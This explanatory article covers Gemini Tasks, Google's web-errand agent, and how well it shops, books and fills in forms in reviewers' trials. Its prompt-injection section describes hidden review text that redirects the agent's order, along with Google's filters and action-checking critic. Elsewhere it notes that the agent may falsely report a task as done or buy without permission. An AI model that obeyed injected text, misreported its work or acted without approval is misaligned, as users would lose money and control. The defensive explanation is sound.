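# How well Gemini Tasks completes real errands on websites

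## What is Gemini Tasks, and who can use it?

Gemini Tasks is a mode of Google's Gemini AI app that carries out chores for the user as well as answering questions. It can look for flights, fill a grocery basket, reserve a table, sort an inbox or phone a garage, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Google launched it in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, for subscribers to its most expensive AI plan. It renamed the mode in October, made it free in six countries on 17 November, and extended free access to about 190 countries in early December. Gemini Tasks is still unavailable in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

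A switch above Gemini's text box lets the user choose between Chat and Task. In Chat, Gemini answers a question. In Task, the user states a goal, and Gemini works out the steps, carries them out in order and sends a notification when it has a result. Google's product page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, describes Gemini in this mode as "a true AI agent rather than just a conversational tool". An agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as opening pages, filling in forms and clicking.

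If a user asks for a good USB-C charger in Chat, Gemini can recommend a few, but the user has to buy one. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the app, had the agent buy one for him. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), a summary of Google's November announcement, Gemini compared chargers, asked Woodward about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and checked out. Woodward also had it book a service appointment for the family's 2019 Honda Odyssey. It called two dealerships at once, waited on hold and put the appointment in the calendar in under five minutes. In a third example, Gemini went through old statements to explain a $389 electricity bill and traced it to a heat pump that was switching on at about 4 p.m., when power cost most.

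Only the charger and the car are errands. An errand is a chore with a checkable result in the world, such as an item bought, a table reserved or a form submitted. The explanation of the bill may be useful, but it is research. It produces only text, and an ordinary chatbot given the same statements could have attempted it. Much of what Google advertises for the mode is similar, including news digests, inbox summaries and slide decks. Errands are a harder test of an agent and easier to mark, because a table is either reserved or not, whereas a digest can be mostly right. Woodward's errands are also launch material from the executive who runs the product, so they show what the agent can do when it works well, but not how often it does.

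Google's help pages divide the agent's work into tasks, schedules and skills. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a guide from the summer, describes a task as a goal, such as planning a business trip to London. A schedule starts a task at a set time or in response to an event, such as an airline delaying a flight. A skill is a set of instructions the user saves for reuse. Up to 15 tasks can run at once, and a schedule does not start if 15 are already running when it comes due. The agent gets information and performs some actions through Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Google services, and through more than 50 outside services, including OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Instacart for groceries. These connections are off until the user turns them on. The agent uses a web browser for everything else.

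Gemini Tasks is separate from Google Tasks, an older to-do list product that the agent has been able to read since late June.

### From Gemini Spark to Gemini Tasks

Google announced Spark in May at I/O, its yearly developer conference. Google promised it to a group of testers that week and, as a beta, to American AI Ultra subscribers the week after, according to its post *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Ultra cost between $100 and $200 a month, according to Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*. Google said only that Spark ran on Gemini 3.5, but a Duke University article of 27 May specifies Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google also released at I/O.

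Google then widened access in steps, according to its change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). On 17 June it began to offer Spark in most countries where the Gemini app works, but not in the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. Hong Kong, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea were also excluded until 14 July, when Ultra subscribers there got access. The larger expansion came on 16 July, when Google opened Spark to Americans on the AI Pro plan, at about $20 a month. This lowered the minimum price of access by four fifths within two months of the announcement. By the end of July, paying subscribers in more than 160 further countries had access, as Thurrott (2026) reported, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) announced it for the Pro plan in Australia, still on Gemini 3.5.

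The new name came with a change to the app's layout. *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported on 12 October that the agent had moved from its own page to the main screen, behind a button marked "Task". Two days later, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) reported the same button on iPhones, but not yet in the web version. Google had removed the word Spark from the button but still used it in the message that introduced the change. Reviews and help pages from before mid-October therefore call the product Spark and describe an earlier version of it.

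Gemini Tasks, previously limited to subscribers, became available for free on 17 November in six countries: the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). All but the US had been on the list of exceptions in June. The free release runs on a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*), and is part of an app with more than a billion monthly users. It appears as a switch on the home screen for what Google calls "hundreds of millions of people".

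*Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reports that Woodward added 184 markets to the existing six on 2 December and credited new Gemini models for the expansion. The newest account, *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích* (Kárník, 2026), dated 5 December, also gives a total of 190 countries and territories and says the whole European Economic Area is excluded. *Gemini Tasks wordt gratis in 190 landen, maar komt niet naar Nederland* (Rietkerk, 2026) says the mode is unavailable in almost all of Europe, on both free and paid plans. Where the mode is available, users must be at least 18 and have Gemini's activity history switched on.

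It is not clear why Europe has to wait. Simons suspects privacy regulation. In September, when Europe had already been waiting for months, The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) noted that Google had given no reason. Woodward has said that the company hopes to enable Europe next, but has given no date. NodoZone's *Google llevará capacidades de Gemini Tasks a Chrome y Android* (2026) reports Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the agent's abilities will also come to the Chrome browser, Android phones and Google's office software.

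### What is free, and what began only in the US

The basic mode is free in 190 countries. In November, Google added phone calls, card payments, and two ways to give the agent work from outside the app, starting in the US. Google's announcement did not list these functions in one place, so Rijo compiled their conditions from its footnotes and instructions. The table follows Rijo's account and adds the December changes.

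| Function | Where | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The Task mode itself | Free in about 190 countries, not in the EU or UK | Adults only |
| Phone calls to businesses | US | Unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska |
| Giving tasks by text message | US | Needs a US number and an eligible mobile carrier |
| Giving tasks by forwarded email | Began in the US | None stated |
| Card payment by the agent | Began in the US, by Rijo's account | Google's announcement named no country for it |

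The payment row is the least certain. Rijo lists payment among the features that start in the US, but notes that Google did not specify where it would be available. The December reports do not settle this. Simons says Tasks can make calls and purchases, but does not say whether people in the 184 new markets get these features, so either may be unavailable there.

Gemini Tasks' ability to use the customer's own Chrome browser, with its signed-in accounts, also started in the US, at the end of July. In September, The Next Web still described it as a feature for American subscribers. This limit matters because so many errands involve an account.

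The service also differs between free and paying users. Kowalski (2026), in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*, reports that a schedule on a free account can run at most once a day, which is enough for a morning summary but too infrequent for catching a concert ticket or a brief sale. According to Google's summer guide, users also have a general allowance, measured in computing effort, that is larger on more expensive plans. Complicated errands use more of this allowance, so a free user may run out sooner than a reviewer with a subscription did.

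### Why a review from May or August tested a different product

Most published trials of the agent were done before the free release, and between May and November Google changed nearly every part of it that affects how it handles errands.

In late May, the agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash and a browser running on Google's computers. The user could take over that browser when needed, according to 9to5Google. The agent could not yet operate the user's own browser, though Google planned to add this. Direct links to Instacart and OpenTable only began to reach Spark on 1 July, so to buy groceries in May, the agent had to use the shop's website without an account unless the user signed in by hand.

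Much of this had changed by August. In July Google said that the agent was more than 50% faster, which Android Authority reported as the company's claim, and that it could read several sources in parallel. The links to Instacart and OpenTable were arriving. From 30 July, US subscribers could let the agent use their logged-in accounts and saved passwords in Chrome, for example to arrange an apartment viewing or start a flight booking. A US reviewer in August therefore tested an agent that could get past many sign-in pages, while a reviewer in another country that same week probably did not. Neither could have the agent phone a business or pay through the card system that Google introduced in November, and neither had Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

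Whether an old result still holds depends on what caused it. If the agent stopped in May because it had no account to use, the July change may well have fixed that, at least for Americans. If it misread a page or picked the wrong date, a newer model may do better, but only a new trial can show that. If a website blocked the agent, a better model might not help. Old successes may not hold either, because shops and booking sites change their pages and rules. A result is hard to use without its date, country and version.

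### How an errand can end

Google warns that the current version can make mistakes. In the November announcement, Woodward wrote that the company had tested the mode extensively to reduce mistakes, but "we haven't eliminated all of them", and asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down. By Rijo's account, Google also said that the agent sometimes leaves the user to make the final click that commits them, such as "Buy", "Reserve" or "Submit". The summer guide gave stronger warnings, calling Spark "an experimental feature in early development", advising against using it for sensitive jobs, and cautioning that users who are offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

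Each errand can be scored as finished, left to the user, or failed. A single score of "worked" or "did not work" would not distinguish a mistake from a case where Gemini Tasks leaves a click to the user.

When a user asks for a table for four on Friday at seven, the errand is finished if the agent makes the reservation itself and the restaurant has it. It still counts as finished if the agent paused to ask for approval, because that pause is a planned check and the user who approves has not done the work. It also counts if the user had to sign in partway through, as long as the agent then completed the rest.

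The errand is left to the user if the agent finds the restaurant, date and time but stops before booking, so the user must press "Reserve" or enter card details. The preparation may or may not have saved time, but the table is not booked until the user finishes.

An errand has failed if the agent gives up, if the site blocks it before it has prepared anything the user can complete, or if it books the wrong evening. A wrong booking is a failure even when the agent reports success, and it can be worse than no booking because someone has to notice and cancel it.

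## How does it carry out an errand on a website?

Gemini Tasks turns a request into a plan, chooses a way to reach the website, and works through the pages one action at a time until it finishes or has to stop. How far it gets depends a good deal on that choice, because a browser already signed in to the user's accounts can get past sign-in pages that would otherwise stop it. Google's fullest description of the process is its August guide to Spark, so some details may have changed.

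Suppose a user needs a new water filter for the fridge and types, "Reorder the filter I bought last spring, just one, for $50 or less." The shop sells only to customers with an account, and this user has one.

### From request to report

A quantity and a price limit are worth including in the request, since the agent otherwise has to ask or guess. Google advises users to keep passwords and card numbers out of the conversation and, when a page needs them, to take control of the browser and type them there.

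Before it starts browsing in Chrome, the agent shows a plan and waits for the user to click "Start Task". Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a second help page from August, advises users to check at this stage that Gemini has understood the request, the page they are on and their personal details. The choice of websites is also worth checking, because Gemini makes it and may give those sites the user's name, contact details, files or preferences. If the plan for the filter names a different shop from last spring's, the user can correct it now with one sentence, whereas later they might have to return the filter.

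To reach the shop, the agent can use a connector, which is a direct link between Gemini and another service, or operate the shop's ordinary web pages in a browser. Google doesn't fully explain how Tasks chooses between them, but two related features suggest that it tries connectors first. Android Authority explained that Gemini Agent, a predecessor of Spark, might not open a browser when connected Google apps could do the job. Google's feature for operating phone apps also tries connectors first. The invented filter shop has no connector, so the agent has to use a browser.

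An agent of this kind works on a page in a loop. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers building their own agents on Gemini models, describes a program that sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text. The program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. Google does not say that Tasks works exactly this way, but the loop helps explain why agents can be slow and how they go wrong. Every click needs another reply from the model, and a mistake at one step carries into the next. To buy the filter, the agent has to open the order history, find last spring's order, match the part number, put one filter in the basket and compare the price with the $50 limit. If it misreads the part number, it can do every later step correctly and still buy a filter that does not fit.

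The user can follow all this in a work panel, which lists the completed, current and planned steps and any files Gemini has read or changed. The user can also interrupt with either of two Stop buttons. The one in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing there. Gemini then tries to continue the errand, and may move to a browser on Google's computers, use another tool or give up. To cancel the errand, the user has to press Stop in the task's text box. Someone who sees the wrong filter in the basket and presses Stop in the side panel could find Gemini still trying to buy it.

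Once the basket is ready, the agent should check its contents against the request and then pause before the final click. Google's guides cover the pause in much more detail than the check. Google warns that the agent may add the wrong quantity, forget an item, click the wrong button or report a job as done when it is not. Because of that last error, a notification from the agent that the filter is on its way is weaker evidence than the shop's own order email. If the agent used the customer's Chrome, the browser history also helps, because Chrome puts an icon beside each site that Gemini visited.

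### Four routes, with different sign-ins

Gemini Tasks can carry out an errand through a connector, the local browser (the user's own Chrome) or a remote browser on Google's computers. A separate Gemini feature, screen automation, operates apps on a phone. The table includes it because reviewers sometimes group it with Gemini Tasks in their tests.

| Route | Whose sign-ins it uses | Works with the device off? | Where it must stop |
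|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | The account the user has linked to Gemini | It should, as it needs no browser | For approval before purchases, messages and some changes to data |
| Local browser | The user's own, including saved passwords if the user permits | No, but the errand may move to the remote browser | For approval before submitting forms; for the user to accept terms or open an account, and sometimes to pay |
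| Remote browser | Any the user has entered there by hand | Yes | At a sign-in page, until the user signs in; for approval before a purchase |
| Screen automation on a phone | The accounts in the phone's apps | No, it runs on the phone | At the final order or payment, which the user completes |

With a connector, Gemini exchanges information directly with the service, which avoids the problems of reading a page. However, it can do only what the connector supports. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) found Google's own connected services faultless, but found third-party apps with connectors more frustrating than apps that Gemini operated on the screen.

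The local browser gives the agent the most access, since the user is often already signed in there. If the shop has signed the user out, the agent can ask permission to use Google Password Manager, which stores passwords in Chrome. The password manager then signs in without giving Gemini the password, and the user can later withdraw the permission for any site. In August this route worked only in Chrome on a computer, and the computer had to stay awake with Chrome open.

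If the user shuts the laptop halfway through, the agent may continue in the remote browser. Google describes that as a separate, new browser, so it is not signed in to the accounts open in the user's Chrome. In the filter errand, the agent could have been signed in to the user's shop account and then, after the switch, have met the shop's sign-in page. It would then wait for the user to open the remote browser from the work panel, take over, sign in and hand control back.

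The user may not have to sign in every time. The remote browser keeps cookies, the small files that identify a signed-in visitor to a site, so a second filter order might not require another sign-in. Gemini may also delete the cookies automatically to protect the user's privacy, and the user then has to sign in again. Two reviewers could therefore give Gemini the same instruction for the same shop and get different results because one had used the shop in that browser before.

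Google is less clear about schedules. Its warning to offline users implies that a schedule can run without them, but in a passage about switching Spark off, Google says that schedules will not run if the device is off. A user who schedules a filter order every six months therefore can't be sure that it will start with the laptop closed.

Screen automation runs an app in a virtual phone environment on the user's handset, and Gemini taps and scrolls there while the user does something else. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page from June, listed it only for certain Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones in the US and South Korea. By late November, according to Singh, it had also reached the Pixel 11 and, on the Pixel 10, users in India, Japan and the UK. Screen automation is separate from Gemini Tasks, which is not available in the UK.

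The phone feature also has a firmer rule about payment. Google's February preview, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), shows a notification that an order is ready for the user to complete in the DoorDash app. When Singh used the feature in November, Gemini likewise prepared the order, then asked for a review of the checkout page and left the payment to the user. Screen automation normally stops at the payment button, so a trial that ends there is poor evidence about whether Gemini Tasks can buy things on a website.

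Besides the limit of 15 simultaneous tasks, browsing has its own limits. In the local browser, Tasks uses a Chrome feature called auto browse. In August, auto browse allowed 20 requests a day on the Pro plan and 200 on Ultra. It also limited simultaneous jobs, but Google did not specify the number. These figures predate free access. It is not clear whether 15 is still the maximum or how many browser errands a free user can run.

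### Confirmation, takeover and refusal

An agent that stops at a checkout may be waiting for approval, waiting for the user to do something, or blocked by the shop. Reviews often describe all three as the agent "stopping", although the remedies differ.

For some actions, the agent pauses for confirmation and takes the step itself once the user approves. Google says these actions include sending messages, changing the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. In Chrome, they also include scheduling events and opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. The user has to be available to answer, but the agent can still finish the errand.

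In a takeover, the user must do a step personally, typically entering a password or card number, accepting terms of service or opening an account. The agent can continue afterwards if the user hands control back. It can therefore still finish an errand after a takeover at the sign-in page, but not after one at "Place order".

A website may refuse an errand by blocking the agent from its pages, rejecting the sign-in or stopping the checkout, even with the user's approval. Steele (2026) notes in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* that Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents' access. The Amazon case involves a competitor's agent, but United's policy concerns agents in general. Gemini can also decline an errand if it recognises the request as harmful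 or outside the product's purpose. Google decides those limits, so they apply even when the website allows agents.

The filter errand could meet every kind of stop:

- **Starting:** The user approves the plan, which is a confirmation. The shop might refuse the agent as soon as it opens the first page.
- **Signing in:** In the local browser, the agent may need only permission to use a saved password. In the remote browser, the sign-in is a takeover unless an earlier session is still open. The shop could also reject the attempt.
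- **Filling in the order:** If the shop has new terms of service, accepting them may require a takeover. Submitting a form with a changed delivery address calls for a confirmation.
- **Placing the order:** The agent may ask for approval and click, or it may leave the click to the user. The shop could still block the checkout after letting the agent fill the basket.

Google's August guides to Spark and auto browse describe that last step differently. The Spark guide lists purchases among the actions the agent completes after a confirmation, while the auto browse guide lists "finalizing financial transactions" among the steps the user may have to take over. Spark used auto browse to operate the local browser, so both descriptions could apply to the same order.

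The November announcement suggests that Gemini completes purchases itself once the user approves them. According to Newsroom America, Gemini pauses for approval before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", and in Woodward's example it checked out through Google Pay. Steele similarly reports that Gemini needs human approval before it gives out payment or private account information. But Rijo reported that the agent still leaves some final clicks to the user. Gemini Tasks can probably now complete some purchases and not others, perhaps depending on the shop and the method of payment, but Google has not said which purchases it can complete.

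Google warns that Gemini may ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do, so one such request does not show that it always hands over that step. Google also warns that auto browse might complete a purchase without permission. In its guides, Google says that Gemini is "designed to" ask or "aims to" ask, but does not promise that it always will.

### Hidden instructions on a page

An agent has to read a website to use it, and the site may contain prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page or message to make an AI agent follow someone else's instructions. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page's text as input, and it may treat the page's text as part of the request.

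SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports Google's warning that attackers can also reach the agent on a legitimate website, through third-party content embedded in a page or material posted by users. A customer review on the filter shop's site, for example, could contain invisible text telling the agent to order ten filters or send them to another address. Google's own examples include an agent that posts private information from the user's email on a public website, and one that changes the delivery address in a phone app.

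Google says that each account's tasks run in their own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the hardware keeps separate from others, and that security teams regularly attack this environment to look for weaknesses. The isolation should keep one customer's files and sessions away from another's. It offers less protection against a bad instruction inside the customer's own errand, since an agent signed in to the shop can order ten filters without leaving its virtual machine. It also cannot isolate the local browser, which runs on the user's computer with the user's accounts.

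Google has also trained models to detect malicious instructions in emails and files, and says these filters remove harmful content before Gemini uses it. Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, works alongside them. When Gemini finds something suspicious, it may show a warning, leave out part of the material or decline to use any of it, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. The filters can only stop attacks they recognise, so an attack worded in a new way may get through.

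In Chrome, a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes. Google Cloud explains that the critic analyses only metadata describing the action and can veto a step that does not fit the user's goal. It is designed this way so that text hidden in a review, which the critic never processes, cannot influence its decision. The check is probably better at catching an action unrelated to the errand, such as emailing the user's contacts, than a subtle change within it, because ordering the wrong filter from the right shop looks much like what the user requested.

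Chrome also restricts the agent to websites and actions relevant to the errand. If the agent tried to follow a hidden instruction to copy the user's address to an unrelated site, this limit should block the visit. It offers less protection when the errand itself involves both private data and unfamiliar pages. Google tells users to watch Gemini especially closely when it uses connected apps such as Gmail in the same chat, or is signed in to sites with financial, legal or medical information.

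The pause before a purchase is a further defence, because a user who sees "10 filters" on the approval screen can stop the order, but it fails if the user approves out of habit. Google calls prompt injection an "open challenge" and says its layers are meant to make attacks difficult and costly. On its help page, it warns that the safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks" and calls active supervision the most important protection. Supervision is hard for an errand in the remote browser, which is useful largely because the user can switch off the computer and leave.

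## How well does it shop?

Gemini Tasks can search shops, compare products and add one to a basket, but there is little evidence about how reliably it completes payment. In the reviewers' trials below, the orders stopped before payment. The only purchase the agent completed was the USB-C charger in Google's launch announcement.

The most detailed of these trials dates from early August, when the agent was still called Spark. Google had connected it to the Chrome browser on 30 July (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance technology writer, tried the new version for TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI*. To let Spark use the local browser, a user needed a paid AI Pro or Ultra plan, a personal Google account, the latest Chrome on a Windows or Mac computer, and Chrome's Safe Browsing protection. The user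 also had to switch on "Let Gemini browse for you" in Chrome's settings and then allow Spark to connect to the browser.

Schwartz has since tested the free version. *Google just made its AI agent free* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 20 November, suggests five everyday jobs for it. The shopping result below comes from the August trial, so it applies to the paid version on Gemini 3.5, not the free one on Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

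### Finding and comparing products

Schwartz wanted a good deal on a 65-inch television. He told Spark to compare prices at Amazon, Best Buy, Costco and Walmart, look for promo codes, calculate the final price after discounts and prepare for checkout. Spark moved between websites and tried different options, then put a television in the basket and stopped for approval.

This job would be tedious by hand, and Spark did it from a single request. However, it is hard to tell how well Spark chose, because TechRadar does not give the model, the price or the winning shop, or report whether anyone checked by hand for a cheaper offer. It also does not report how long Spark took, so the saving in effort is Schwartz's impression.

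The request was vague. Two 65-inch televisions can differ greatly in quality, and "a good deal" could mean the lowest price or the biggest discount on a better set. If Spark compared a basic model at one shop with a better model at another, the price difference would not show which shop was cheaper. A shopper who knows the model number can avoid this problem by including it in the request.

The agent can also ask questions as it shops, and when it bought Woodward's charger, it asked about wattage. This was important because a charger that suits a phone may be too weak for a laptop. TechRadar does not mention any such question about the television.

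Google says that when Spark browses for a user, it draws on connected apps, earlier chats, location and the websites where the user is signed in. Some of the shopper's preferences may come from these sources, which could save the user from answering some questions. The agent could also recommend different products to two people who make the same request, so one reviewer's good result may not carry over to another shopper.

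For the Android Authority trial published on 27 November, Singh asked Gemini to find Uber options for a trip to the airport and to check whether prices were unusually high. Gemini opened the app, listed the cost of each type of vehicle and reported no surge pricing, Uber's term for higher fares at busy times. The trial suggests that Gemini can find and read prices in a commercial app, but it is weak evidence about how Gemini Tasks handles a shop's website. Gemini used screen automation, not Gemini Tasks. It also only did research, because Singh had not asked it to order a car. Taxi fares are easier to compare than televisions, because every ride goes to the same place.

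### Discount codes and price drops

An agent can find a discount code on the web without knowing whether it works. Codes expire, and some are only for new customers or certain products. The dependable test is to enter the code at checkout and see whether the total falls.

In one of its trials in May, when Spark was new, TechCrunch asked it to find savings at Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain. It found some, but one promo code was invalid. That matters little if the shopper notices before paying and the order is still worth placing.

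An invalid discount code does more harm when the agent uses it to choose between shops. Suppose a television costs $520 at one shop and $500 at another, and the agent finds a $40 code for the first. The code would lower the price there to $480, so the agent fills its basket at that shop. If the code is invalid, the first shop charges $20 more than the second.

Schwartz's request called for this kind of calculation at four shops. To be sure of each final price, Spark would have had to put the television in a basket at each shop, try any codes it had found, and perhaps sign in to see a member's price or a delivery charge. TechRadar reports only one basket and does not say whether Spark found a code for the television or whether a shop accepted one. The trial therefore shows that the agent can attempt a search for discounts, but not that it can find one.

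The $10 code for Woodward's charger is the only reported saving on a completed purchase in these cases.

A shopper who can wait may also save money by asking the agent to watch a price. TechCrunch tried this in May too, and found that Spark checked only every two weeks, so it would miss most short sales. A check every 14 days has about a 21% chance of catching a three-day sale that starts on a random day, and a 50% chance of catching a week-long one.

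A daily check would catch any sale that lasted at least a full day, if the agent read the price correctly and the item stayed in stock. The once-a-day limit on free accounts should allow this. A user should state the interval in the request and check it in the plan, because otherwise they might wrongly assume for two weeks that the agent is checking the price every day.

### Filling a basket

Schwartz's television reached the basket, and Google promised no more than that in its instructions for Chrome at the time. Google listed "Compare products, search for deals, and add items to your cart" among the uses of auto browse, along with making restaurant reservations and booking travel accommodation. It therefore described some bookings as complete jobs, but shopping only as far as the basket.

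Groceries are harder to buy than a single television, because the agent has to get many items and quantities right and a shop may have several versions of each item. Singh used screen automation to have Gemini add a few items on Blinkit, an Indian grocery delivery app, and repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier on Zomato, an Indian restaurant delivery app. Singh found the results satisfactory, though they took some back-and-forth.

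Singh had to give Gemini permission to use each app separately, and could then watch it work in a small window. Gemini left the payment to Singh, as the phone feature normally does.

A repeated coffee order is about as easy as an order can be, because the earlier purchase settles the café, the drink and the size. Gemini only has to find it and check that it is still available. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page on the company's online store, suggests harder requests, such as the ingredients for a taco night for four people or a vegetarian lasagne. Gemini would have to decide how much cheese four people need, choose a brand and pack size, and find a substitute if the shop had run out. Singh's short list and repeat order do not test those decisions, where Google's warnings about forgotten items and wrong quantities would matter most.

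Gemini Tasks may also be able to order groceries through the Instacart connector, which Google's *Gemini Spark updates* recommended in June for weekly orders. The agent would still have to choose quantities, such as how much cheese to buy. None of these trials used the connector, so they did not test what may be the agent's best way to order groceries.

### Paying for the order

The television errand ended with Spark waiting for approval. TechRadar does not report any approval from Schwartz or any payment. The museum ticket errand in the same trial also stopped at a request for approval. Schwartz called the pause "exactly the right balance between useful automation and common sense".

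Spark prepared for checkout, as Schwartz had asked, so the trial counts as a success at filling a basket. Spark left the purchase to the user, and the television had not been bought when Schwartz's account ended.

The trial stopped before Schwartz approved the order, so it is also unclear whether Spark would then have placed it itself. Google's August guides differed on this, as did press reports. TechRadar says Spark pauses for approval and then continues, while Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use your Chrome logins and saved passwords* reported that Spark hands control back to the user before sensitive actions such as payments.

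A single approval may not be enough to complete a purchase. Google says Chrome shows a notification when the agent needs the user, with a "Check your task" button that opens the right tab. If the user has to pay personally, they can use "Take over task" to control the page and "Give back task" to let the agent resume.

Woodward's charger purchase is the only case in which the agent continued through payment. It used Google Pay, Google's service for paying with stored cards. Steele reports that users can set a budget for purchases.

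The example shows that the agent can complete at least one purchase. Neither Newsroom America nor Steele names the shop or gives the charger's price, and both could affect how hard the purchase was. A shop that accepts Google Pay and lets customers order without an account would be easier for the agent than one that requires them to sign in and type a card number. A $20 accessory would also be an easier test than a television, since a buyer is more likely to approve it quickly and a shop may have less reason to run extra checks.

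Reports of shopping with "Gemini" can also refer to Gemini's ordinary chat, which let users buy things before Spark existed. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, a help page from March, describes a "Buy" button beside some products from selected merchants on the Gemini website. The whole purchase takes place inside Gemini, but the user still chooses the product, presses the button, reviews the order, and pays using a card and address saved in their Google Account.

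Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa shop my kids' back-to-school supplies*, published on 8 August, is uncertain evidence about the Spark agent. Its title names Gemini but not Spark, and the comparison may have used Gemini's chat. The chat's results would not show how Spark would handle the same list on a shop's website.

### Which parts of shopping work

The table lists the trials in date order. The May and August trials used Spark on a paid plan, and Singh's trials used phone-app control instead of Gemini Tasks.

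| Date and version | Request | Result | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, early Spark (TechCrunch) | Find savings at Walgreens | Savings found, with one invalid promo code | Discounts |
| May 2026, early Spark (TechCrunch) | Watch a price | Checked only every two weeks | Price checks |
| Early August 2026, Spark in Chrome (TechRadar) | Compare 65-inch televisions at four shops, seek codes and prepare for checkout | One television in the basket; no saving reported | Stopped for approval; no payment reported |
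| 17 November 2026, launch example (Woodward) | Buy a USB-C charger | Bought, with $10 off | Finished, by Google's account |
| 27 November 2026, phone-app control (Singh) | Check Uber fares to the airport | Prices listed, with no surge | Information only, as requested |
| 27 November 2026, phone-app control (Singh) | Add a few groceries on Blinkit | Satisfactory, after some back-and-forth | Payment left to the user |
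| 27 November 2026, phone-app control (Singh) | Repeat a coffee order on Zomato | Satisfactory, after some back-and-forth | Payment left to the user |

The evidence is strongest for search, since the agent found usable products or prices in several of these cases. How well it compares products is less certain. It can visit several shops and choose something, but nobody in these cases checked its choice against a careful manual search. It is probably useful for producing a shortlist, but a buyer spending several hundred dollars should still check the model number and the delivered price.

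Applying discounts is the least dependable step before payment. One code failed, one worked in a company example, and the television trial has no reported result. Shoppers can't count on a promised saving until it appears in the shop's own total.

The television trial showed that the agent can fill a simple basket on a website. A long grocery list on a website remains untested here, and Singh's phone orders suggest only that it might work. Google has shown the agent completing one purchase. An independent trial of buying would need to continue past the approval screen until the shop sends an order email.

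## How well does it book, fill in forms and phone businesses?

Gemini Tasks can plan an outing, find a restaurant that takes online reservations and fill in a simple form. There is much less evidence that it completes a booking. In the most detailed trial, from August, it may have reserved a restaurant table, but the account is ambiguous. In the same trial, it got only as far as asking for approval with the museum tickets and the library card application. Since November the agent has also been able to phone American businesses, but the only reported result of a call is the car service appointment in Google's launch announcement.

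### A family day out

In the August trial of Spark in Chrome, Schwartz asked it to plan a day out for two adults and two toddlers. Spark compared opening hours, checked travel times and put the stops in an order that made sense to Schwartz. It also found a restaurant and prepared to buy museum tickets.

This planning is harder than comparing televisions because each choice limits the others. For example, if a museum opens at ten and the restaurant is half an hour's drive away, only some lunch reservations will work. Schwartz would otherwise have had to switch between maps, museum websites, restaurant reviews and booking pages. TechRadar doesn't name the museum or restaurant, give any times, or report whether the family went. Schwartz judged the schedule by reading it, and so could have missed a wrong opening hour or an underestimated travel time.

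It is also unclear whether Spark booked the table before or after Schwartz approved it. According to TechRadar, Spark found a restaurant "and reserved it", then prepared the ticket purchase and asked Schwartz "to approve the bookings". The word "reserved" suggests that Spark had already booked the table and asked only about the tickets, but the plural "bookings" suggests that it had only chosen a table and a time, and was waiting for approval of both.

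If Spark did reserve the table first, that was the only errand it finished in the TechRadar trial. In that case, it may also have skipped a confirmation, since Google says it designed the agent to ask before submitting web forms. Schwartz could have approved the reservation earlier, as part of the plan. TechRadar does not mention an email from the restaurant, which would show whether the table was booked.

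Spark prepared the ticket purchase and stopped for approval, as it had with the television. TechRadar does not report that anyone bought the tickets.

### A library card application

Schwartz also asked Spark to apply for a child's library card. Spark first checked that it had the right address and other details. It then opened the library's website, filled in the contact information, mailing address and other saved details, and stopped at the final submission page for approval.

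Checking the address first was sensible, because an old address in a Google account would otherwise end up on the form. Spark paused at the end for a planned confirmation, so it would probably have submitted the form itself if Schwartz had approved. TechRadar does not report that Schwartz approved or that the library issued a card.

An agent that uses a parent's account to fill in a child's application could easily confuse the parent's name and date of birth with the child's. TechRadar reports no such mistake, but it does not list what Spark entered in each field.

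Schwartz called the form short and expected Spark to save more time on medical or insurance forms. It could plausibly do so for names and addresses, which such forms often request several times, but this is less likely for operation dates or medicine doses, which may not be in the user's Google account. The trial didn't test a form of this kind, and Google's warning against using the agent for sensitive jobs would cover many of them.

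### Can it book through Resy yet?

TechCrunch's May review, *I put Google’s 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work*, reported that Spark could not regularly book a favourite date-night restaurant through Resy, an online reservation service, or look for flight deals on a booking site of the user's choice. The reviewer found Spark "somewhat lacking" because so much of what people do online takes place outside Google's services.

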